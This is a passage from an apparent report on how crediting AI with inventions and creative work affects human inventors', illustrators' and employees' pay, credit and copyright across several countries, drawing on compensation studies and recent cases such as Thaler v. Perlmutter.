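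| Who counts as an inventor | Each person's share | Cost to the university |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, postdoc and student | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| The same three and the specialist who trained the AI | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Professor and postdoc only, with the student's part credited to the AI | $150,000 | $300,000 |

The university pays the same in every case, so it gains nothing by crediting the AI. The student's colleagues do gain, because each of them gets an extra $50,000 if she is left out. Leaving her out could make the university lose its patent and end the licence income, but her colleagues would still make more money on average if that risk was below one in three. It is also hard for a student to object, because she may need the professor's reference.

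The colleagues could also reduce her share without removing her from the patent. If inventors divide the money by contribution, they could say that the AI did half of what she claims and cut her share from, say, 20% to 10%. She would lose $30,000, and the colleagues would not put the patent at risk, because it would still name her. Agreeing on percentages before the licence earns anything would protect her better than agreeing on them afterwards.

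German universities must pay inventors 30% of the income from an invention. The share factor doesn't apply, so the university can't deduct anything for its laboratory or its AI. On €1 million of licence income, the inventors together get €300,000, however much the AI helped.

### Where AI credit threatens pay most

The legal risk of leaving out an inventor also differs by country. In Germany, naming the wrong inventor is not in itself a ground for revoking a patent, and in Britain it carries no penalty, according to WIPO. A British court can revoke a patent granted to someone who wasn't entitled to it, but an employer that owns its staff's inventions is usually entitled to the patent regardless of which employees it names. So a German company that leaves out one of several inventors can save more in inventor pay than an American company can, and has less reason to fear losing its patent.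 The main deterrent is the chance that the employee will claim the money she is owed.

Inventors have the most to lose from AI credit where their pay depends on how much they contributed compared with their employer. A fixed bonus is safer as long as the company still names them as inventors. Where the law requires no extra pay for inventions, they have little to lose.

| System | When inventors get extra pay | How the amount is set | What AI credit could change | Threat to pay |
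|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | The employer takes over the invention | Broad criteria, including company aids | The weight of those aids | High |
| Germany | The employer claims the invention | Formula with a share factor | The score for company support | High, but the table limits the loss |
| Japan | The employer acquires the patent rights | Company rules, or a court weighs contributions | The rules, or the employer's contribution | High if a court decides; otherwise depends on the rules |
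| France | The employer owns or claims the invention | Agreements and contracts, or a fair price | Who owns outside inventions, and their price | High for a fair price; lower for fixed bonuses |
| United Kingdom | The patent is of outstanding benefit | Fair share of the benefit | The inventor's percentage | High for the few who qualify; little for others |
| China | The patent is granted, and again when it earns money | Agreement or company rules, otherwise legal minimums | Whether the employee counts as an inventor | Moderate |
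| Universities | The patent earns licence income | Set portion, divided among inventors | Who shares, and in what proportions | Low from the university; higher from colleagues |
| US companies | The company has promised a bonus | Often a fixed sum per inventor | Whether the company names the employee | Low |

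## What named inventors and their colleagues earn from patents

Inventors earn more after a patent, but in the United States and Finland most of the money goes to the company's owners and other staff. It is harder to say how much of an inventor's gain depends on being credited, because inventors might have earned more anyway.

### What German inventors receive under the statute

The most direct evidence comes from Germany, where the employer owes the statutory payment only to an inventor. Harhoff and Hoisl surveyed inventors living in Germany about European patents dating from 1993 to 1997. Of the roughly 3,350 who replied, 1,983 were employees who answered all the necessary questions. They reported their inventor pay as a percentage of annual gross income.

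Inventors had received an average of 1.8% of a year's income for the patent in the survey, and 8.3% for all their patents together. Most had received very little or nothing. The most anyone received for a single patent was a full year's income, and 18 inventors received more than that for all their patents combined.

On a salary of €70,000, 1.8% is €1,260. The chassis engineer's €250,000, spread over ten years, would come to €25,000 a year, or 36% of that salary. But her patent is worth €5 million, whereas the median inventor in the survey valued theirs at between €100,000 and €300,000. Even that range is probably high for German patents in general, because Harhoff and Hoisl deliberately included more patents that other applicants had cited or competitors had opposed.

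The patent's value had the strongest effect on pay, and each inventor received less when more inventors shared the patent. Firm size and technical field made no difference. Better-educated and more productive inventors received payments that were a smaller percentage of their salary, probably because they held higher positions, for which the official formula gives a lower share. An engineer in production would therefore lose a larger part of her income than a head of research if their employer credited the same invention to an AI.

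These figures leave out raises and promotions. The survey also didn't compare inventors with similar employees who had invented nothing, so it can't show how a patent affects a career.

### How American firms share the gains

*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked US patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers. It studied firms applying for their first patent, half of which had no more than 17 employees. Within the same technical area and year, it compared firms whose application the patent office allowed at its first decision with firms whose application it rejected at that stage. The two groups' finances had followed similar paths before the decision, so the decision is the most likely cause of later differences.

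Only patent applications in the top fifth by predicted value had a detectable effect. For these, an initial allowance raised the firm's surplus (wages plus operating profit) by about $12,400 per employee per year and average earnings by about $3,700. Workers thus got roughly 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus and the owners got the rest, though the workers' share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 57 cents.

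Inventors' earnings rose by about $16,900 a year and other employees' by about $2,200. The study defined inventors as anyone ever listed on a patent application, and they made up about 9% of the staff. At these averages, a firm with two inventors and fifteen other employees would pay the inventors a total of $33,800 more a year and the others a total of $33,000 more.

The gains were very uneven among employees. Earnings in the top quarter of a firm's pay scale rose by about $8,100, but there was no effect in the lower three quarters. Men gained about $5,900 on average, while women had no measurable gain. Company officers' pay rose enough to account for the whole rise in average earnings. In such small firms, an inventor may well also be an officer, so part of the inventors' gain may be pay for running the business.

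Employees who had joined the firm by the year of the patent application and stayed gained about $7,800 a year, but new hires gained nothing measurable.

### What inventors, co-workers and owners gain in Finland

Toivanen and Väänänen (2010), in *Returns to Inventors*, linked US patents to the earnings records of Finnish employees. Inventors received a temporary reward of 3% of annual earnings when a patent was granted. Those whose patents were often cited by later patents, a common sign of importance, were earning 30% more three years after the grant. On a €70,000 salary, that is €2,100 for an ordinary patent and €21,000 a year for a highly cited one.

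*On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) extended the question to everyone else in the company. The study combined Finnish income records for 1988 to 2012 with European patent data and conscripts' intelligence test scores, which limited it to men born in 1961 or later. It matched each inventor with a man who was similar in education, age, region, industry, firm size and test score but had never invented anything or worked alongside an inventor. It matched co-workers and owners in the same way, within their own occupational groups.

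| Group | Rise in wages after the patent application | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Owners of at least half the company | 27.9% | 44.6% |
| White-collar co-workers | 2.1% | 21.8% |
| Blue-collar co-workers | 2.3% | 25.7% |

A typical co-worker's percentage gain was less than half an inventor's, but there are many more co-workers, so as a group they received six times as much as inventors did. The owners' figure is the least certain. It fell to about 13%, and was no longer statistically significant, when Aghion and colleagues dropped people whose firm's size was unknown, most of whom worked in small businesses. But the division counts only wages, so owners who took their gains as dividends or left them in the company received a larger share than the table shows.

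Blue-collar workers in Finland did much better than low-paid workers in the American firms. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. For example, many of the American firms were tiny and had never held a patent, and the Finnish data exclude women.

### Why these gains don't measure the loss from AI credit

Kline and colleagues' figure of $16,900 a year is an estimate of what American inventors gain when their firm benefits from a patent. It is not an estimate of what an inventor would lose if her employer credited an AI, because the study compared firms that did and didn't win an early allowance, and the inventors in both groups were named on the applications.

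Kline and colleagues think firms pay more after a valuable patent mainly to keep people who would be hard to replace. Retention rose most in the groups whose pay rose most. They estimate that replacing an established employee costs a firm about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and that employees receive roughly 73% of that cost in higher pay. Employees who stayed shared in the gains even if they had never been listed as inventors.

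If this explanation is right, credit and pay can change independently. Suppose the chassis engineer is the only person who knows how to adapt the design to next year's model. She can still ask for a raise after a press release credits the AI. But if the AI lets any competent colleague adapt the design, she could lose her bargaining power even though the company names her on the patent and praises her. A study that found inventors' pay fell after their employer adopted AI might therefore be measuring how much easier they had become to replace.

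Workers who left the American firms earned no more if the patent office had allowed the application than if it had rejected it. Kline and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the patent made these workers look more able to other employers. It is weak evidence about the value of an inventor's reputation, because most of these workers weren't inventors, and those who were could point to the published application even if it had been rejected. It remains unclear what happens to an engineer whose name is missing from the application.

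A different problem with the Finnish figures is that inventors were already earning about 4% more than their matched counterparts in the four years before the application, measured against the year before that. The premium afterwards was only about one percentage point higher. Their employers may have begun to reward promising work early, or these men may have been better at their jobs in ways that schooling and a test score don't capture. The same doubt applies to the 30% premium for highly cited patents, since people who make important inventions might have had large raises without them.

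Some of the Finnish premium may also be a statutory payment, since Harhoff and Hoisl list Finland among the few countries whose rules on employee inventions are comparable to Germany's. An inventor would lose that payment if the company successfully denied that she had invented anything, but she might keep a raise she had won by threatening to leave.

The German average is therefore the better estimate of the immediate loss, at least for an employee with a legal claim. The larger American and Finnish figures show how much inventors can gain from a successful patent, and an unknown part of that gain depends on being credited.

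### Who was left off patents before AI

Research teams already divided credit unequally before they had AI systems to share it with. This is hard to study because a patent lists only the people who got credit, so finding others who might have deserved it requires another source.

In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) used university payroll records of who was paid from which grants between 2013 and 2016 to reconstruct 9,778 American research teams. They linked these teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents. Anyone on a team's payroll a year before it published an article or applied for a patent counted as a potential author or inventor.

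After adjusting for job title, time spent on the team and differences between teams, women were 13% less likely than men to be named on a given article and 58% less likely to be named on a given patent. The patent gap was about 0.8 percentage points, because the average team member had only about a 1.3% chance of being named on any one patent. Rank also mattered a great deal. During the period, 46% of faculty members were named on at least one article or patent, compared with 19% of graduate students and 9% of research staff.

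Payroll records show who worked in a laboratory, but not who contributed to a particular invention. Part of the patent gap could come from men and women with the same job title doing different tasks. The results for individual fields are also less firm than they first appeared. In an *Author Correction* (2023), Ross and colleagues replaced their statement that the gap was statistically significant in five of thirteen fields with a statement that a gap remained in eight.

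Ross and colleagues also surveyed 28,000 scientists, of whom 2,660 answered. Of those, 43% of women and 38% of men said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to. Among those who gave a reason, 49% of women and 39% of men said others had underestimated their work. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

Lissoni, Montobbio and Zirulia (2013) used scientific papers to look for inventors missing from patents. Academic researchers often both publish and patent a discovery, so anyone listed as an author on the paper could have been an inventor too. The researchers compared the words in the titles and abstracts of Italian academics' papers and patents, kept the 680 closest pairs, and checked which of each paper's authors were missing from the patent.

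Most authors were missing from the patent, but that proves little, since running an experiment can earn someone authorship without making her an inventor. The study therefore used the order of authors as a rough guide to contribution. In the fields it covered, the first author has usually done the most work and the last author leads the laboratory. As expected, first authors were 16 percentage points less likely than middle authors to be missing from the patent, and last authors were 12 points less likely.

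Among first authors, ten years of publishing experience reduced the chance of being left off the patent by about 13 percentage points. Women in first or last place were also more likely to be left off than men in those places. Author order is an imperfect measure of contribution, however, because the head of the laboratory often decides it too.

In *Misallocation of Scientific Credit*, Lissoni, Montobbio and Zirulia repeated the exercise for several European countries, using 1,154 patents and 2,299 papers. Women were about 6 percentage points more likely to be left off the patent, and the least experienced author on a paper was about 5 points more likely. The gap for the least experienced author was 7 points when a company or an individual owned the patent, but only 2 points, and not statistically significant, when a university or public research body did.

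Lissoni and colleagues conclude that university involvement helps junior and female scientists, because a university cares about its staff and makes it easier for them to object. This is plausible for juniors, although the difference between 7 and 2 points could be due to chance. The estimates don't support it for women, because female first authors were 11 points more likely than male ones to be missing from company-owned or individually owned patents and 12 points more likely for university-owned ones.

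All of these teams included academics, so they may not be typical of a carmaker's design department. On companies, Harhoff and Hoisl cite a 1992 study in which 27.9% of German inventors complained that superiors were named in invention reports because of their rank. In their own survey, only 1.8% mentioned this. Harhoff and Hoisl consider the problem overstated, but they had asked for opinions of the law in general, so inventors may not have thought to mention their bosses.

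### Who would lose most from AI credit

The inventors of a few very valuable patents have the most money at risk. Junior contributors have less money at stake but are more likely to lose credit, because they are less able to object. Most colleagues would lose nothing as long as the patent survived.

Few inventors of any rank challenge their employer. Germany's arbitration board received 87 requests in 2002, when the employee inventions act covered at least 300,000 patents in force. Harhoff and Hoisl cite one researcher who took such low numbers as a sign that the law worked well, and another who thought employees feared for their careers. If fear is the reason, a well-known senior inventor is in the best position to complain, and she may also decide how the team describes the AI's contribution.

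Lissoni and colleagues use a simple model to explain why junior scientists give in. A senior scientist proposes how to divide the credit, and a junior who did most of the work can accept or contest the proposal. If the patent credit is worth *v* in total, each should get *v*/2. If the junior contests, she loses *L*, for example through damage to her career. Being first author on the paper is worth *F* more to her than being a middle author.

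- If *L* is less than *v*/2, she would contest her exclusion from the patent, so the senior scientist includes her.
- If *L* is between *v*/2 and *v*/2 + *F*, she accepts first place on the paper and stays off the patent.
- If *L* is more than *v*/2 + *F*, the senior scientist can take both from her.

Suppose the patent credit is worth €20,000 and first authorship an extra €30,000. If a dispute would cost a junior scientist €6,000, she gets her €10,000 share of the patent credit. If it would cost €15,000, she settles for first authorship of the paper, and if it would cost more than €40,000, she gets neither.

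In the model, a junior who objects is certain to win. An AI system makes that less certain, because the senior scientist can say that the software had the idea. If the junior's chance of winning falls to one in two, the expected value of the €10,000 falls to €5,000, which is less than the €6,000 cost of objecting, so she would give up a claim she would have pursued before. A junior engineer in a company is even worse off, because there is usually no paper to offer her in exchange.

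As with university royalties, a junior employee's senior colleagues may gain if she isn't named as an inventor, and so may accept the company's account. Her work is also easy to confuse with the software's. If she wrote the instructions, ran the tests and sorted the results, her manager may not notice that she also changed the design.

Colleagues who weren't inventors gain from the company's extra profit, whoever gets the credit. They would lose out only if the company credited the AI carelessly enough to lose the patent. In the example of the American firm with 17 employees, the fifteen colleagues could then lose $33,000 a year together, nearly as much as the two inventors. Going by the American results, most of that loss would fall on managers and other well-paid staff. In a Finnish company, blue-collar workers would have a good deal to lose too.

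The owners keep whatever the company saves on inventor pay, but they would also lose the most if it damages the patent. In the same firm, their share of the gain would be about $155,000 a year.

### What studies of AI adoption would need to measure

None of these studies covers the years since companies began to use generative AI widely. The Finnish income data end in 2012 and the American university payrolls in 2016, and the German survey covered patents from the 1990s. The studies can't show whether companies that adopted AI now list fewer inventors or pay them less.

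Counting the names on patents before and after adoption would not show whether the company had left people out, because a shorter list could also mean that a smaller team had done the work with the AI's help. The list might stay the same length if the company named people who had contributed little in order to protect an invention that was mostly the AI's.

A better study would start with everyone who worked on a project, as Ross and colleagues did using university payrolls. It would then use invention reports and the AI system's logs to establish what each person contributed. Since teams adopt AI at different times, researchers could compare teams already using it with similar teams that are not. They would also need to track pay and promotions for several years, separately for people the company named as inventors, people it left out, and colleagues with no claim to be inventors. Few outsiders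 could do this without a company's cooperation, because invention reports and AI logs are usually confidential.

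## Copyright in work made for an employer or client

Few countries give authors a payment calculated like the one German inventors receive, so what an illustrator or writer can lose when a company credits an AI depends largely on whether she ever owned the copyright. Most employees in the United States never own the copyright in work they make for their employer.

### Works made for hire in the United States

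US law treats an employer as the author of whatever its employees create as part of their jobs, and calls the result a work made for hire. The employer keeps the copyright for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner.

A freelancer owns the copyright in what she makes for a client until she signs it away. The client can become the legal author only if the work falls into one of nine categories in the Copyright Act and both sides sign an agreement that it is made for hire. The categories are a contribution to a collective work such as a magazine, part of a film or other audiovisual work, a translation, a supplementary work, a compilation, an instructional text, a test, the answers to a test, and an atlas. Illustrations for another author's book can count as supplementary works. A logo, a novel or a picture for a tea packet is in none of the categories, so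 it isn't a work made for hire even if the contract calls it one.

Clients sometimes argue that a freelancer was really an employee. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity had commissioned a sculpture of a homeless family and given the sculptor, James Earl Reid, detailed instructions. The Supreme Court held that he was not an employee. He worked in his own studio with his own tools for less than two months, and the charity gave him no employee benefits. Who supplies the tools is one of the factors, so a client that makes a freelancer use its AI system slightly strengthens its claim that she was an employee. That factor alone probably wouldn't be enough.

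A freelancer who signs away her copyright can later take it back. If she made the transfer in 1978 or later, she can end it during a five-year period that begins 35 years after signing, or a few years later under some publishing contracts. She must give between two and ten years' notice. If she has died, her spouse, children or grandchildren can use the right, and no contract can remove it in advance. It covers only US rights, however, and the client may keep using adaptations, such as a film, that it made before the transfer ended. The right doesn't exist for works made for hire, which is one reason clients like that label.

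Suppose a tea company buys the copyright in a drawing of a fox for its packaging for $8,000 in 2026, and the drawing still earns $20,000 a year in 2061, when the illustrator can first take the copyright back. Ten years of that income would be worth about $154,000 in 2061, or $28,000 in 2026 at a discount rate of 5%. That is more than three times her fee, but few drawings stay in use that long. If one in twenty does, the right to take the copyright back is worth about $1,400 to her on average.

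An illustrator on the company's payroll would have no such right. Moral rights under US law wouldn't help her either, because they exclude works made for hire and cover only original artworks and small limited editions. If her employer credits its AI with the fox, she may lose a bonus or a piece for her portfolio, but she wouldn't lose any copyright, because she never held it.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and the AI as employee

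Stephen Thaler, who brought the DABUS patent cases, also tried to use the work-made-for-hire rule to claim copyright in an AI-made picture. In 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as its owner. He told the Copyright Office that the machine had created the picture autonomously. He argued that he could be the picture's legal author because he employed the machine, just as a corporation can be the author of work made by someone it hired.

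The Copyright Office's Review Board rejected Thaler's argument that the picture was a work made for hire because he had no contract with the machine. A district court also rejected it because the rule applies only when there is a copyright for the employer to claim, and this picture never had one. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal on broader grounds, holding that a human being must be the original author of every work, including a work made for hire.

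The judges drew this conclusion from the Copyright Act as a whole. The Act bases the length of copyright on the author's life, lets the author's widow or children end a transfer, requires the owner's signature on transfers and refers to the intentions of joint authors. The judges conceded that none of these is a condition of authorship in itself. For example, married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law did not let them own property.

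Thaler's best argument was that the Copyright Act treats corporations as authors even though they, like machines, have no children or lifespan. The court answered that the Act says an employer is "considered the author", not that it is the author. On this reading, a human author's rights pass to the employer instantly, by operation of law. An animation studio's copyright in a background therefore begins with the employee who painted it, and if the studio says its AI painted the background, it denies the human authorship its copyright depends on.

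The appeal court refused to rehear the case. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, Thaler repeated the argument about corporate authors when he petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2025. The Solicitor General, who represents the government there, replied, as the appeal court had, that an employer is only "considered" the author. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that he also cited the right to end copyright transfers, which passes to an author's heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The ruling therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the human-author rule in a later case.

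Thaler's more promising argument was that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit didn't consider this argument because he hadn't raised it before the Copyright Office. The court also said that requiring a human author doesn't stop people from getting copyright in works they make with AI. Most creative workers now face the question of how much they must contribute to such a work to get copyright in it.

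### How much human input is enough

The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments before its January 2025 report on copyright in AI-generated work, which recommended no change in the law. The Office decides case by case whether work that falls between AI-assisted and purely AI-generated qualifies for protection. It rejects claims based on prompts alone because it sees prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and because the same prompt can produce very different pictures (IP & Media Law Updates, *Copyrighting AI and Art*, 2026).

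A person can still own what she visibly contributes. If she draws a fox by hand and her drawing remains recognizable in the AI's output, she keeps copyright in the drawing. She can also own creative changes to the output, or a creative selection and arrangement of several outputs. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works containing some AI-generated material. If a work contains more than a trivial amount, applicants must disclose it and describe what the human author did.

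Two lawsuits challenge the way the Copyright Office applies these rules. In one, Jason Allen seeks copyright in *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and refined in Photoshop. The Office offered to register his Photoshop changes if he gave up any claim to the AI-generated parts, but he refused. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result, and that the Office therefore holds AI users to a stricter standard. The government replies that Midjourney made the expressive choices. The case was still undecided in early July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

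Allen's comparison with photography has some merit, because a photographer who takes 600 pictures and keeps one owns that picture. But the photographer also chooses the subject, the angle and the moment, and the camera records the scene in front of it. With a prompt for a forest at dusk, the software determines where every tree stands. Allen's long series of prompts brings the process closer to photography, but it is hard to tell how much closer without comparing the prompts with the picture.

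Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, told an AI program to render his own photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. IP & Media Law Updates considers his facts potentially stronger, since the photograph was his and he chose the style. The photograph remains his whatever the court decides. The dispute is about the painted version, for which the program supplied the brushstrokes. If either man wins, the Office might only have to look more closely at each application.

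Some Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-generated work. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, the court found infringement of an AI-generated picture because the plaintiff had determined some of its details through his prompts.

If American courts moved in that direction, freelancers who write their own prompts would gain full copyright, including the right to reclaim it 35 years after transferring it, but employees who write prompts would gain nothing, because their employers would own the resulting works. Clients might also start writing the prompts themselves to claim authorship, and hire freelancers only to tidy up the result.

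### When a client says the AI made most of the picture

To see how AI credit affects a freelancer, suppose the tea company had paid the illustrator $8,000 only for permission to use the fox picture on its packaging, and she kept the copyright. She drew the fox by hand, had an AI paint the forest behind it, then arranged and retouched the whole picture. The fox becomes popular, and the company wants to put it on mugs. She asks for $30,000 for the copyright. The company replies that an AI made most of the picture and offers $5,000.

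If an illustrator draws a fox for a company's picture and an AI system generates the forest around it, the company can print the forest on its mugs without asking her. It needs her permission to use the fox, which is the part it wants. This is true even if the forest fills nine-tenths of the picture, because the proportion isn't what matters in law. If she has kept dated sketches, she can use them to prove that she drew the fox. What each side owns depends on what a court finds.

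| What the court finds | What the illustrator owns | What competitors may copy |
|---|---|---|
| She drew everything | The whole picture | Nothing |
| She drew the fox and the AI painted the forest | The fox, and perhaps her arrangement of the two | The forest |
| The AI made both, and she arranged and retouched them | Her arrangement and retouching | The fox and the forest, without her changes |
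| The AI made everything | Nothing | Everything |

If the company persuaded a court that the AI had made everything, it would save $30,000, but any competitor could sell the same fox on its own mugs. Suppose exclusive use of the fox is worth $200,000 to the company. By the same calculation as for the chassis patent, the company can expect to gain only if crediting the AI raises the chance of losing that exclusivity by less than 15 percentage points. The risk is far higher if the company publicly says the AI drew the fox.

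A private negotiation is less dangerous for the company. If the illustrator can't afford a lawyer and accepts $5,000, the company gets a signed transfer and can then tell everyone that she drew the fox. Its emails could still cause trouble years later if it sues a competitor who demands its records. The company would do better to credit the AI only with the forest, which competitors have little reason to copy.

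If the illustrator had already transferred the copyright, crediting the AI would mainly reduce what she could take back in 2061. She would recover the copyright in the fox but not in the AI-generated forest, which never had one. The contract sets her fee and any royalty, and unless it says otherwise, the company owes them even if the picture has no copyright. But many contracts make a freelancer promise that the work is her own original creation. Under such a contract, the company could claim that she broke the promise by using AI and demand some of the fee back. She can avoid this by telling the company in advance which parts she will generate with AI and getting its written consent.

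A client might also leave the illustrator out by having an AI imitate her earlier work. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his art. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that he had not shown substantial similarity between the covers and his art. Copyright doesn't protect a style, so an artist in this position has a claim only if recognizable parts of a particular work survive in the new image.

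If the AI made the whole fox picture, the company would gain by hiding that. The easiest way to do this in the United States would be to say that an employee drew it. A company that registers a work made for hire names itself as the author, so the employee needn't sign anything, may never hear of the application, and gets neither credit nor money. (Under patent law, an inventor normally has to sign an oath.) Naming a freelancer would be less attractive, because she could claim the copyright back 35 years later. A company that knowingly files a false application can lose its registration, which it normally needs before it can sue anyone for copying an American work. But the Copyright Office has no routine way to find out who made a picture.

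### Places where the company keeps rights in AI output

Britain is one of the few countries where a company can claim copyright in a picture even if it admits that no person created it. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever arranged the creation of a computer-generated work as its author. The UK Government says that with a general-purpose AI, this will usually be the person who entered the prompt.

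Protection for such works lasts 50 years from the end of the year they were created, instead of the author's life plus 70 years. They carry no right to be named as the author or to object to distortion of the work.

This changes little for most British employees, since their employer already owns the copyright in what they create on the job, and they usually can't insist on a credit for work the employer has authorized. A freelancer has more at stake because British clients don't automatically own the copyright in what they commission. The tea company would need her to transfer the copyright in the fox. But if it could show that the picture was computer-generated and that its own staff had written the prompts, it would own the copyright without paying her for it, and could still stop competitors from copying the picture. If the same argument succeeded in the United States, anyone could use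 the picture.

If she had written the prompts herself, the rule would probably make her the owner, though without the right to be named. A client could argue that it chose the AI system, paid for the account and specified the picture. British courts have rarely had to decide who made the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the judge thought the designer of a computer game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. That reasoning may help the developers of AI systems more than the freelancer or the client, although developers often give up their claim. OpenAI, for example, told the British government that it doesn't claim copyright in its systems' output.

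The rule may also be impossible to apply to many works. It covers only original works, and a work is now original only if it expresses its author's own creative choices. A computer-generated work, by definition, has no human author to make those choices. The government admits this apparent contradiction, but thinks a court is unlikely to conclude that the rule can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect.

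In its March 2026 report, the government proposed to abolish the rule unless evidence of its value emerges. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping the current protection. Creative workers were heavily represented among respondents, but AI companies also showed little interest in keeping it. The government found very little evidence that anyone uses the protection. When it asked organizations how abolition would affect them, only 34% answered, and 41% of those expected a negative effect, most often because they feared confusion.

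The government hasn't yet acted on the proposal. In the letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, October 2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was responsible for the subject and complained that the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take.

Even if Britain abolished copyright in computer-generated works, companies would keep some rights. British law protects sound recordings, films and broadcasts without requiring human creativity, as a reward for investment, and treats a recording of birdsong much like a recording of a song. An advertising agency that had an AI compose and perform a jingle would own the recording but not the tune, so a competitor could have musicians play the tune again but couldn't copy the recording. The composer whom the agency no longer hires would get nothing from the recording or the tune.

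India has a similar rule on computer-generated works. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the Indian Copyright Office was willing to accept an AI-generated work, but not DABUS as its author. The Office rejected the application after Thaler refused to amend it. A company willing to name a person as the author would not face this objection.

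Ukraine has gone further by creating a separate right for output that no person took a direct part in making. Its copyright law, in force since January 2023, calls such output "non-original objects" generated by a computer program. The right belongs to whoever owns the program or has a licence to use it, lasts 25 years and includes no right to be named. Works that people create with the help of a computer fall under ordinary copyright.

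It therefore matters who holds the software licence. If a Ukrainian studio pays for the AI account, it can say that the AI made a picture and still have 25 years of exclusive rights, with no author to pay or name. A freelancer who uses her own account has a much better claim, though she may sign it away in a contract. The studio gives up the much longer term of ordinary copyright, but 25 years is usually enough for a game character or an advertising image. This kind of rule rewards a company most for crediting the AI, because the company may lose very little while the employee or freelancer loses all rights.

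Companies can also protect work through design and trade mark law. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to German law by the Munich firm TEAL, explains that an application to register a design doesn't have to name a designer, and that AI-generated designs qualify if they are new and look different enough from earlier ones. A company can register a logo as a trade mark whoever or whatever drew it. If the tea company registered its fox as a trade mark for tea, competitors couldn't sell tea under the same fox even if the drawing had no copyright, though they might still print it on posters. Crediting the AI with a logo is therefore less risky for a company than crediting it with a children's book.

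### What authors keep in Germany, France and Lithuania

In much of continental Europe, the person who creates a work keeps some rights in it even after an employer or client has paid for it. These rights require a human author, so a company has something to gain by crediting an AI.

In Germany, authors can't transfer their copyright during their lifetime and can only grant rights to use the work. They can claim fair pay in return, and can demand more if the work later earns so much that the original pay looks disproportionately low. A contract can't exclude these claims in advance. The cameraman Jost Vacano received about 204,000 marks for his work on the film *Das Boot* (1981). In 2008 he began litigation for a larger share of its earnings, which lasted more than a decade.

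Suppose a German publisher paid an illustrator €5,000 for a character that later earned €1 million, and a court considers 5% a fair share. She could claim another €45,000. If the publisher shows that an AI created much of the character and the court halves her share, her claim falls to €20,000. If the publisher shows that she contributed nothing creative, she can claim nothing more. An employee's salary normally covers the uses that the employer's business requires, so for employees such claims matter mainly when a work is unexpectedly successful.

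She would also lose her moral rights, including the right to be named. According to Chambers, these attach only to protected works, and a wholly AI-generated picture is not protected. The publisher couldn't stop others from copying the character, because Germany has no fallback right like Britain's or Ukraine's. But it could still use the character, and it might not mind the copying if it had already sold most of the books and toys it expected to sell.

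The credit printed on a work affects who has to prove authorship. German law presumes that the person whose name appears on copies of a work in the usual way is its author. If the publisher prints the illustrator's name in the first edition, it will have to disprove her authorship when she asks for more money, but if it prints "images created with AI" instead, she will have to prove she is the author. Chambers reports that people enforcing copyright in AI-assisted works increasingly have to prove the human creative process. She has a reasonable case if she selected and edited outputs over several rounds, but usually not if she only wrote one prompt. Her case is even weaker if an AI agent planned the work and chose among its own drafts.

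A German company can hide the AI's part in a work more easily than an American one, because copyright in Germany requires no registration and the company doesn't have to state on a form how the work was made. But the EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated material, and a competitor can use a label as evidence. The company also takes a risk if it puts an illustrator's name on a picture she didn't make. She can object under the general right of personality, which protects people against false attribution, although she might welcome the credit and the pay that comes with it.

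French employees start from a stronger position because their employer must get them to assign the copyright. An employment contract can't assign all future works in advance, and an assignment must list each right along with the purpose, place and duration of its use. French companies often fail to meet these requirements. The main exceptions are software and collective works, such as encyclopedias, in which the individual contributions merge and the company that directs the project owns the whole.

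Suppose a toy designer in Lyon leaves her job after drawing forty characters, and her employer never obtained a valid assignment of her copyright. The company needs her permission to keep selling the toys, and she can demand payment or sue. If the company can show that an AI created the characters, she can do neither, and she also loses the moral right to be named as their author, which French law would not have let her waive. The company then owes her nothing, even for past infringement, but competitors can make the same toys unless it has registered the designs. A company with a valid assignment faces no such claim, so employers that failed to obtain one have the strongest incentive to credit an AI.

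In Lithuania, the rights in an employee's work normally return to her after five years, so her employer's interest in crediting AI changes over time. During the first five years, a publisher needs its staff illustrator to be the author of her pictures, because otherwise it has no exclusive rights in them. Once the rights return to her, the publisher has to buy them back or stop using the pictures, unless it can show that they never had a human author.

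If a book brings in €10,000 a year by then and the illustrator asks for €2,000 a year, the publisher would gain by showing that an AI made the pictures, as long as competition from copies costs it less than €2,000 a year. That is quite possible for an old title with modest sales. But a publisher that has credited her for the pictures for five years, and perhaps relied on that credit to threaten copiers, will have trouble convincing a court that the AI made them.

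## Writers, musicians and translators whose pay depends on credit

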